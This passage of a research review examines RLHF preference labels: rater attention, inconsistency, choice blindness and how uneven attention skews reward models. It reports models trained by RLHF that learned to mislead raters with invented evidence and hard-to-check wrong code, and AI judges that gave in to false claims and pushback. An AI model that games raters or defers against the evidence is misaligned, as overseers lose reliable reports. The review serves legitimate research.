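| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The answers were equally incorrect, so the increase in rater error must come from how the model argued for them or wrote the code. On the reading task, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and made up more believable evidence. With the first reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance and so can't be due to random error alone.

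Raters made more errors after the model was trained, though they didn't try less hard. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. Both tasks also paid them more for correct answers. So a developer could not have told from the time raters spent that their labels had become worse.

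The programming task shows how a sensible shortcut can fail. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full benchmark uses about 34. Wen and colleagues mimicked this habit by using two easy tests as the reward. Raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed those two tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49).

After training, the model produced some wrong programs that passed every test the raters wrote. In one example, the rater's tests exposed the error in the untrained model's program, which passed 58% of the full benchmark's tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 27%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, which made it harder for raters to find errors by reading.

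Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so they can't say how many of these errors more time would have prevented. But people could answer the reading questions, since the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

### Did ordinary training produce the misleading answers?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice and concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. Other researchers later examined the code and disputed this.

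They found that during training on the reading task, the language model saw only about the first 482 tokens of each passage, which usually wasn't enough to work out the correct answer. The reward models didn't see the passage, so they couldn't check whether an argument matched it. The language model could therefore do little to earn a higher reward except sound more convincing. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with the code cutting off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

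The critics then repeated the training with the chatbot-comparison reward, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. When they gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage, accuracy this time rose along with the reward. When they again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the language model, accuracy was much lower, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. So the newer model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the experiment with human raters.

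Wen's group replied that many developers cut texts short because they lack the computing power to train on long ones. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They still called the misleading behaviour unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary training. A developer who wanted correct answers about a passage would normally let the model read it, and the original paper didn't mention that the model couldn't read it. The size of the increase in raters' errors is therefore a poor guide to other RLHF systems. The models were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters.

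The measurements of the raters are more reliable, because the raters could see the passage even though the model in training couldn't. Before the disputed training, the raters were already wrong about 42% of the time on the reading task and 31% on the programs. The results after training still show how often people accept a well-argued wrong answer when they have little time to check it, regardless of how the model learned to write one.

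### Judging one part at a time

If raters struggle with long outputs, developers could ask them to judge shorter pieces, which should help when an error lies within a single piece. In Wen and colleagues' study, the untrained model's programs were often divided into small functions, and raters could easily find the faulty one. The trained model's programs had fewer such divisions, and raters had to rely more on tests.

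Some evidence from reward models suggests that raters might even be able to skip the second half of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the ends off responses in existing preference datasets and trained reward models on the rest. On a standard test for reward models, accuracy was 75.9% with either full responses or only the first half, 76.4% with the first 40%, and 69.9% with the first quarter. On another dataset, training on the first half instead of full responses raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%.

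Qi and colleagues' results are compatible with two explanations. A response that starts well may usually continue well, so the opening is enough to judge it. Or the people who made the labels may have read mainly the openings, in which case the labels would contain little information about the rest, and a reward model would lose nothing by ignoring it. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may improve test scores while moving models further from what people value.

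Another approach keeps the whole text but divides the judgement into criteria. Yang and colleagues had the lawyers score some of the documents against expert-written checklists, adding points for particular content and deducting them for faults such as invented facts. The document of higher intended quality got the higher score only 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 67% when lawyers chose between two documents. Scoring a single document also took a median of 4.7 minutes, more than twice as long as a comparison. Both documents got the same points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria, so most criteria didn't help distinguish better work from worse.

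The advantage of comparing whole documents may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. Yang and colleagues estimated that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents were the same length, which is close to the checklists' 54%. The two figures come from different sets of judgements, and the lawyers didn't use the checklists on the lengthened documents. Still, comparing whole documents may have worked better partly because lawyers could see which document was longer, and in the original documents the longer one was almost always the excellent one.

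Raters who see only one part at a time also miss errors that depend on how the parts fit together. In the answers that Friedman and colleagues used, the conclusion could contradict the analysis even when each step was sound, so a rater would need to see both to find the error. Wen and colleagues' untrained model sometimes argued for one answer at the start and the other at the end, which raters noticed because they saw the whole argument. The same problem could arise with a record of an AI agent's work. Each command might look reasonable on its own, even though a later one deletes the file that an earlier one was supposed to save.

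## Do raters have settled preferences that more attention would reveal?

In models of costly attention, the difference in value between two responses always exists before the rater starts to read, and attention only determines how much of it shows in the label. That seems right when a rater overlooks an invented quotation, because more reading could correct the label. It is less obviously right when a rater has to say which of two stories ends better, or whether a chatbot should have taken a side in a political argument. The rater may never have thought about the question before and may have no existing judgement for more attention to reveal.

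Survey researchers have studied this question since the 1960s. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review that research and apply it to preference data. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were barely related. Later researchers found that people without an opinion often give an answer anyway, called a non-attitude, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. The psychologist Paul Slovic described people who do form a preference, but only when asked. The same person may choose A over B and then give B the higher score.

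John Zaller, a political scientist, suggested that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose a rater could think of ten considerations about two responses, six of them favouring A. If one comes to mind at random, the rater chooses A 60% of the time. If three come to mind and the majority decides, this rises to 67%. A rater who thinks of all ten always chooses A. More attention then uncovers a definite answer, as the costly attention models assume. Zaller's account differs from those models if the wording of the question or the order of the responses affects which considerations come to mind or how much each one counts, even after long thought.

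### Fifty raters and 200 swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters recognise their own choices. Its method comes from experiments on choice blindness. Researchers in those experiments asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data. After some choices, Wu showed the rater a new page with only one response, described it as the one they had selected, and asked why it was better. In four of the 20 trials, it was the response they had rejected.

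Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Eleven raters made all 18 objections, and the other 39 objected to none of their four swaps. Nine of those 39 described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed and kept quiet, or worked it out only when asked.

AI models sorted the raters' reasons by which response they seemed to describe, and Wu reports checking the results by hand:

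| What the reason described | Number of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rater objected to the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the rater had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details that were only in that response |
| The swapped response | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that the chosen response didn't have |
| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

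In one case, the prompt asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The rater chose a response that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

### What does a missed swap mean?

A rater who misses a swap may still have had a preference. In 69 of the 200 swaps, the rater gave a reason that fitted the response they had originally chosen, apparently without reading the page closely enough to see that it showed a different one. Raters objected to another 18 swaps, so in 87 cases the rater evidently had some basis for the original choice.

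Imperfect memory may explain many of the rest. The raters had just read two short texts on the same subject and could no longer compare them. Some pairs were probably very similar, since Wu excluded only pairs whose texts differed by about a tenth or less. A rater who remembered choosing the clearer explanation, but not its wording, could reasonably look at the displayed text and describe what was clear about it.

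The 42 reasons that described the swapped response are the best evidence for preferences formed while answering. They are ambiguous, though, because the page asked raters to explain why that response was better, and some may simply have done so. Showing raters both responses again, without saying which they had chosen, would help distinguish these explanations. A rater who makes the original choice again probably had a preference and missed the swap. One who chooses the swapped response may have taken on a new preference, as people did in the earlier face experiments that Wu cites.

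The idea that attention takes effort predicts missed swaps quite well, because once raters have chosen, they gain nothing by checking that the page shows their choice correctly. Since the swap came after the choice, ordinary labelling would have recorded the label the rater intended, so Wu's result doesn't mean that 91% of labels are unreliable. It is better evidence against using raters' written reasons to check their labels, because reasons for swapped responses were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

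### AI judges and flipped labels

Wu also ran a version of the test on 15 AI models from eight companies, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and gave its reasons. Wu then told the model, in a neutral tone, that it had preferred the response it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

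The models could still see their first answer, so this mainly tested whether they consulted it. When that answer contained only the choice and no reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and suggested reconsidering. Among the 13 models for which this test was valid, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This result is better evidence of how readily the models defer to a user than of whether they have preferences.

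Wu reports that models accepted false claims more often when their preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if the model had chosen the response that human raters rejected, which measures disagreement with people rather than how weak the preference was.

In a separate experiment, Wu flipped some of the labels in Anthropic's data at random and trained reward models on the result. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the reward signal (the average difference in score between chosen and rejected responses) for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving it took about 33%. The smaller model's accuracy in predicting the unaltered test labels fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30%.

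Those two results are consistent. Suppose one response has a reward advantage of 3, so raters choose it 95% of the time. If one label in six is flipped, the share falls to about 80%, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives an advantage of only 1.4. The reward model still ranks the better response first, so the usual accuracy test hardly detects this kind of damage, as Wu says. But Wu flipped the labels deliberately, and the experiment with raters doesn't show how many labels are wrong in practice.

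### The same rater, asked again

Repeating a question is a more direct way to find out whether someone has a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated or similar items in two datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. These scores are not preference labels, but developers use such ratings for similar purposes.

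Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar items that the same rater had scored, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the two responses weren't identical in 71 of the 136 cases, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. In an appendix, they used a much larger pool of pairs with the same similarity threshold and found a rate of 55%.

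The clearest cases are the 44 in which the same rater scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them on a scale that runs from no preference to a genuine one:

| Category | What produced the scores | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but answered anyway | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
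| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot, from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater had a real view that wasn't yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

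They recommend leaving non-attitudes out of training, correcting the task where it causes artefacts, and treating constructed preferences with caution.

The categories depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that they put every inconsistency about a greeting in that category. A rater who moved the slider carelessly would leave the same record as one who had no preference. And because the researchers classified only inconsistent cases, the table can't show how common non-attitudes are.

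Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. Raters' scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical terms. The rater may have formed a view from the wording, or may not have understood the second prompt. The effort of paying attention can explain a misunderstanding, because a rater who looked up the terms would probably have given both prompts a high score.

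Changed answers alone don't show that a rater lacks a settled preference, either. If a rater chooses one response with probability p each time, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched 68% of the time, which corresponds to a p of 80%. A rater with a settled preference who reads imperfectly could easily choose the better response that often. For comparisons where participants had first reported a slight preference, the corresponding p is about 71%.

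### Who gets filtered out?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

For their filter, Ghafouri and colleagues didn't use repeated questions but grouped the prompts by type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a group. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much within one type of harm as across all of them, and they treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

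But someone with firm views can also get a high ratio. Suppose two raters score five prompts about explosives, three asking about history and two asking for instructions. One rater finds the whole subject dangerous and gives all five a 95. The other gives the historical questions a 10 and the requests for instructions a 95. The second rater will have the higher ratio, even if they would give exactly the same scores a month later. Their average is also much lower, at 44.

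Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent raters are biased towards permissiveness. The correlation could equally mean that the filter removes people who judge each prompt separately and keeps people who judge by topic. Their statistical model supports this second reading. About half of the variation in the ratio that the model leaves unexplained comes from the type of harm, and only about a tenth comes from lasting differences between raters.

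The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 13 points are the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points, only half as much. To get verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority. Compared with using all the raters, 17 prompts changed verdict when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the other half. They don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts, but the two counts add up to about that share if the dataset has about 150 prompts. In that case, removing the less consistent half would flip about 11% of verdicts. Splitting the raters at random would also flip some verdicts, but they don't report how many.

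Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection about carelessness by noting that inconsistencies remain among raters who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a rater can pass a few checks and still skim difficult prompts. Researchers could find out what the filter removes by asking the excluded raters to score the same prompts again. If their scores change more than other raters' scores do, and change less when they have to read carefully, the filter is removing careless raters. If their scores stay the same, it is removing a viewpoint. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering leads to a better reward model.

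### Tired and distressed raters

A preference may also change during a session, or from one day to the next. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of labelling. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines data from 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 images. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Others changed more gradually, and one partly recovered after a decline. These are selected cases, and average accuracy was 94.9%. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), a laboratory study of people labelling conversations, participants began to show signs of fatigue after an hour.

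In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs were most common. Tired raters may have been repeating themselves, but a change in the texts could have had the same effect. Even without fatigue, the average run in a random sequence is 1.5 when three labels are equally common and 1.8 when one label makes up 60% and the others 20% each.

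Other studies found little change in raters' judgements. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled phrases in research papers as annoying or not. One gave the same label to 61 of 80 hidden repeats, and the other to 67. One of them used "annoying" more often in the second batch, on a different day, but neither drifted much within a batch. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated the similarity of two responses gave stable ratings when they saw the same pair later in reverse order. Different people agreed only modestly with one another (a chance-corrected 0.37 for overall similarity), so a rater's judgements can be stable even when other raters disagree.

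It is unclear how much fatigue affects preference labels. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates tired raters, but its literature search found no figures for how fatigue affects specific tasks, so the simulation uses assumed ones.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained distress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. If distress affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, the overall share of labels favouring it rises by 3 points, however many labels the developer collects.

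These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of such a shift among preference raters. Researchers and journalists have documented serious psychological strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe material, some of whom may work for the same contractors as preference raters. This makes such a shift plausible, but doesn't show that strain changes preference labels.

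The audit Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose wouldn't show this either. It would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure how much validation the models offer. The pilot would use three versions of Tulu 3, an open model for which GPT-4o supplied preference ratings. The audit could show that models behave differently when users are distressed, but many features of training could cause that. They say that establishing the cause would require records of individual raters or controlled experiments, such as one comparing labels from people in neutral and stressful conditions.

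### What raters believe about the agent

There is experimental evidence that a rater's beliefs can change their preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of videos of a self-driving car. In one video the car drove faster, in a way that could lead to an accident if it made a mistake, and in the other it drove more cautiously. Both drives were legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

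People who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had watched the good drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had watched the crash would have the more cautious average about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the group that watched no video.

Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, partly because many failed the attention checks. They also used only answers that people were extremely confident in. Since the first video could have affected how confident people felt, selecting answers this way may have contributed to the difference.

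The result is consistent with these raters having settled preferences. Suppose a rater values a fast trip at 10, a slow trip at 5 and a crash at −50. If the rater thinks fast driving leads to a crash 5% of the time, driving fast is worth 7 on average, and the rater prefers it. At 10%, driving fast is worth 4, and the rater prefers the slow trip. The rater's values are the same in both cases, and the first video changed only what the rater expected the car to do.

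A developer would want those expectations to be accurate. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and sometimes moved at random. For three of the four rates of random movement they tried, training worked best when the simulated rater assumed the correct rate. They recommend showing raters typical examples of the current agent's behavior, including its failures. Showing only its best or worst moments would manipulate the labels.

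### Telling the two accounts apart

A model of costly attention can fit most of these findings. Fatigue would raise the information cost, κ, and so push raters towards their default, η, such as picking the longer response. If distress makes comforting responses more attractive at a glance, the model can represent this as a change in η. Raters' beliefs about what the car can do change the value they expect from each drive. A rater who reads the same pair imperfectly can give a different answer each time.

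If the default can take a new value for each wording, mood and time of day, the model can fit almost any set of labels without predicting them. The model also can't distinguish a rater who has no preference (Δ = 0) from one who pays no attention (β = 0), because both follow their default.

The model can't account for an irrelevant influence that remains after the rater has considered everything relevant. Δ is by definition the judgement the rater would reach at that point, so it can't depend on how someone worded the question. The model also can't account for distress that changes what a rater values even after careful thought, unless Δ itself changes with the rater's mood. Nobody has tested either case with preference raters, because the studies of wording and strain didn't control how much people read.

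An experiment could vary both how much attention raters pay and how the question is worded. Half of the raters would compare pairs as usual. The other half would have to read both responses in full, and would get unlimited time and a verified list of factual errors. Within each half, some raters would say which response they would rather receive, and others which they would rather not receive. These questions are equivalent when there are only two responses. All raters would judge the same pairs again a few weeks later.

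| If raters have | Their repeated answers, with more attention | The effect of wording, with more attention |
|---|---|---|
| Settled preferences | Match more often | Shrinks towards zero |
| Preferences formed while answering | May match more often under the same wording | Remains |
| No preference | Match no more often, apart from any shared default | Remains, if there was one |

Suppose 60% of ordinary raters favour response A under one wording and 45% under another. If careful reading brings both figures to about 70%, the raters probably had settled preferences but weren't reading closely enough to express them. If the figures become 75% and 60%, careful reading has changed people's answers, but the wording still affects them.

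The design needs some pairs with a planted error, to confirm that the extra reading makes raters notice more. It should also offer a "no preference" option, since without one, a rater who finds two responses equally good can look like a rater with no opinion. Repeated answers are not enough to show that a preference was already settled, because careful reading may create an opinion that the rater then remembers. Comparing the two wordings helps, because an opinion formed while answering can be stable and still depend on how the question was first worded.

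## What does uneven attention do to the reward model?

When attention takes effort, the log odds that a rater chooses A over B are

η + βΔ

where Δ is the value difference, β the attention multiplier and η the default. Xing lets β and η differ from pair to pair, and works out what a reward model with one score per response learns from the resulting labels.

A β that is the same for every pair only rescales the scores. Problems begin when raters find some differences easier to see than others.

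Suppose good formatting adds 1 to a response's value and an invented quotation subtracts 5. Raters notice formatting at once (β = 2) but rarely check quotations (β = 0.1). From pairs that differ in only one of these ways, the reward model learns to add 2 for good formatting and subtract 0.5 for an invented quotation. It then scores a response with both 1.5 above a response with neither, although the first is worth 4 less. These scores fit the training labels perfectly, so checking the fit won't reveal the error. A default can have the same effect. If raters habitually favour length, the reward model adds something to the score of every long response.

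### Three responses in the wrong order

In other cases, no set of scores fits the labels. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, then A has to score 2 more than C. The log odds of A over B and of B over C must therefore add up to the log odds of A over C. Xing proves that scores can reproduce the log odds only if every loop of comparisons adds up in this way. When β varies between pairs, the loops often don't add up.

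Xing's example has three responses, with values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. To make it concrete, imagine that A is an excellent but long and technical answer, while B and C are short and nearly identical, except that C contains an obvious mistake. Raters can easily tell B from C, but comparing either of them with A is hard work. There is no default, and ε is a small positive number:

| Pair | Value difference | β | Log odds for the better response | Share choosing it if ε is 0.4 |
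|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But the log odds of A over B and of B over C add up to 6ε, while the log odds of A over C are only ε, so no scores can fit all three.

Training finds the closest compromise. Fix C's score at 0, and call the other two scores x for A and y for B. If the developer collects each pair equally often and the log odds are small, Bradley–Terry training comes down to minimising the squared errors:

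(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε. The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so B ranks first, although most raters prefer A to B and A is the best response.

The reversal remains when the scores are calculated without the approximation. With ε at 0.4, the exact scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The reward model therefore predicts that 53% of raters will choose B over A, but 60% choose A.

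*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) helps explain why B wins. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A but 88% against C, for an average of 64%. B scores higher because raters can easily see that it is better than C, which is irrelevant to whether it is better than A.

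This reversal requires quite uneven attention. If the other two log odds are both ε, B overtakes A only when the log odds of B over C exceed 3ε. The result also depends on how often the developer collects each pair. A would come first if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs. Collecting more labels in the original proportions would only increase the statistical confidence in the reward model's ranking of B as best.

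Real preference datasets rarely contain such triangles, because they often include only two responses to each prompt. A single pair can't form a loop, so giving each response its own score would always fit the data. But a reward model has to apply what it learned from one prompt to others, so it can still carry over a mistaken trade-off, as in the example with formatting and quotations. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* also points out that limited data and the need to generalise obscure the voting rule in practice.

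### Why more labels don't settle it

Labels alone can't separate β from the value difference, and an unknown default adds to the ambiguity. Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B, which corresponds to log odds of about 0.4. Each of these explanations fits equally well:

| What is happening | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and raters read carefully | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but few raters notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
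| The responses are equally good, and A looks better at a glance | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B is better, but A looks better at a glance | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

With a million labels, we would know the 60% very precisely but still couldn't rule out any of the four rows. Xing proves that for any number of pairs, and any proposed rewards and attention multipliers, some choice of defaults makes the proposal fit the labels exactly. A larger network can't solve this problem either. A Bayesian method would give an answer, but where several explanations fit the labels equally well, that answer would come from the developer's prior assumptions.

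If raters have no default (η is zero) and β is above zero, the majority label for each pair shows which response is better, and in the three-response example this gives the correct order. The labels don't show how much better it is, because values of 2, 1 and 0 fit them, and so do 100, 1 and 0 with smaller multipliers for the pairs that include A. The size of the difference matters in reinforcement learning, where a large gain on some prompts can outweigh small losses on many others.

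Another option is to assume that β varies by rater and not by pair. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for votes between chatbots, jointly estimating a multiplier for each voter and a score for each chatbot. Because all voters share one set of scores, a voter whose choices closely follow the scores gets a high multiplier. The estimates are still ambiguous, because doubling every multiplier and halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes the same sign problem in systems that learn rewards from several experts, where choosing the wrong sign would train the system to pursue the opposite of what the experts want. *am-ELO* resolves the ambiguity by requiring the multipliers to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most voters are responsible.

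These multipliers measure how well a voter agrees with the overall ranking, not how closely the voter paid attention. If most voters overlook a kind of error, the few who catch it will get lower multipliers. Liu and colleagues suggest warning or excluding voters whose multipliers fall below a threshold, which could remove the most careful voters.

### How much does one label tell?

Low attention also makes each label less informative, and the loss is larger than one might expect. If β and η are known, the information that one label gives about Δ is

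β² q(1 − q)

where q is the chance of choosing A. This quantity, called Fisher information, determines how precisely a developer can estimate Δ from a given number of labels. When β falls to a tenth, information per label falls to about a hundredth.

The number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/β² because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels. When two responses differ in value by 1, raters choose the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, but only 52.5% of the time if β is 0.1. The margin over 50% is about a tenth as large, so detecting it takes about a hundred times as many labels.

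Xing turns this into a lower bound on the number of labels a developer needs to find out which response is better. Suppose Δ is either +δ or −δ, β is known and there is no default. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion at or below α, the number of labels n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

For a 5% error rate and a δ of 1, the bound implies that any method needs at least about 3 labels when β is 1 and 324 when β is 0.1. Ordinary methods need more; a simple majority vote takes 11 labels in the first case and around 1,080 in the second.

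The bound gives developers a reason to pay for careful labels. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the minimum number of labels from 324 to 81, so it is the cheaper way to learn which response is better if the price per label rises less than fourfold. If β is zero, each label is as random as a coin toss and reveals nothing about the responses, so no number of labels is enough.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

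Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. The dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and keeping only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, Xing had 32 connected models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The test measures how much of the log odds a single score per model can't reproduce. Xing squares each pair's log odds, weights them by the number of votes and calculates what share of the total is cyclic, meaning that it comes from loops in which the log odds don't sum to zero. That share would be 31% in the three-response example, but it was 4.2% in the Arena votes.

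Chance alone produces some cycles because each pair has a limited number of votes. To allow for this, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which the Bradley–Terry model was exactly true. The cyclic share in the simulated sets averaged 2.5%, and few reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). A single score per model therefore doesn't fully explain the real votes.

The evidence depends somewhat on how ties are treated, which made up 31% of the votes. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the result weakened to p = 0.06 on the same pairs and was not significant once pairs with few votes were included. Xing suggests that ties dilute the signal because many carry little information. With ties excluded, the result held whether the minimum was 50, 100 or 200 votes per pair.

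Even if the cycles are real, uneven attention may not be the cause. Pooling people with different tastes can produce cycles even when everyone reads carefully. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Pooling prompts can do the same if some models are better at code and others at prose. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles occur when different qualities decide different comparisons, which can happen within one person too. It also cites a proof that comparisons of two responses can't reveal which types of rater are in the pool, and that rankings of three or more are needed.

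Xing acknowledges that pooling could explain the cycles. As with even splits, giving the same people much more time could help tell the explanations apart. Cycles from inattention should shrink, while those from differences in taste should remain.

The misfit is also very small. Using one score per model loses 0.0034 bits per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after allowing for noise. For closely matched models, that is about the loss from predicted win rates being off by 2 percentage points. No loop of three models stood out after accounting for how many Xing examined. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) notes that preferences with a cyclic part form cycles only when that part dominates. Here it is 4.2%, which is far from dominant. An error of this size might swap two nearly tied models, but it is unlikely to put a weak model above a strong one.

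This is only limited reassurance about reward models, because they score individual responses, not whole chatbots. Uneven attention can also have consequences other than cycles. In the example with formatting and quotations, the cyclic share would be zero even though the reward model gives the worse response the higher score.

Some researchers have proposed reward models that can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic part to the usual score, so the model's prediction for a pair depends on more than a separate score for each response. In the three-response example, such a model could learn that raters prefer A to both B and C. But it would also fit choices raters made because they missed something, so it could not correct the mistake in the example with the quotation.

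### Giving suspect labels less weight

If a developer could tell which labels came from poor judgement, training could give them less weight. In the method of Horter and colleagues, the language model that judges each label gives the chosen response a bias score D between 0 and 1, and the label's β becomes

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

The main experiment used a k of 30 and a threshold θ of 0.4. A score of 0.3 therefore gives a β of 0.95 and a score of 0.5 gives 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch.

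Horter and colleagues took most of their data from CogBias, a collection of about 30,000 test cases covering 30 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on the first number one sees. They left out the stereotyping cases and turned each remaining case into a choice between the least and the most biased answer. They simulated the labels, by default giving each question three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer.

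With this method, the language model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time on this data, compared with 42.4% before training and 1.8% after training with a fixed β of 1. Lower fixed values did no better, because a fixed β weakens correct and biased labels equally and leaves the biased ones with a three-to-one majority. With the judge's weights, three biased labels at 0.05 each start with a combined pull of about 0.15, against 0.95 for the correct label. When biased and correct labels were equally common, accuracy was 82.7% with the judge and 47.9% without.

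A smaller experiment on BRU, a set of 205 questions with 21 used for testing, shows where the improvement comes from. When the judge scored only the chosen answer, the trained model was correct 54.6% of the time. When the judge scored only whether the situation was likely to cause bias, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%). The second version is closer to Xing's model, in which β is the same whichever answer in the pair the rater picks. Lowering β for a whole pair can't reverse a majority. The method reversed it because the judge assessed which answer was right, so it is closer to correcting labels than to measuring attention.

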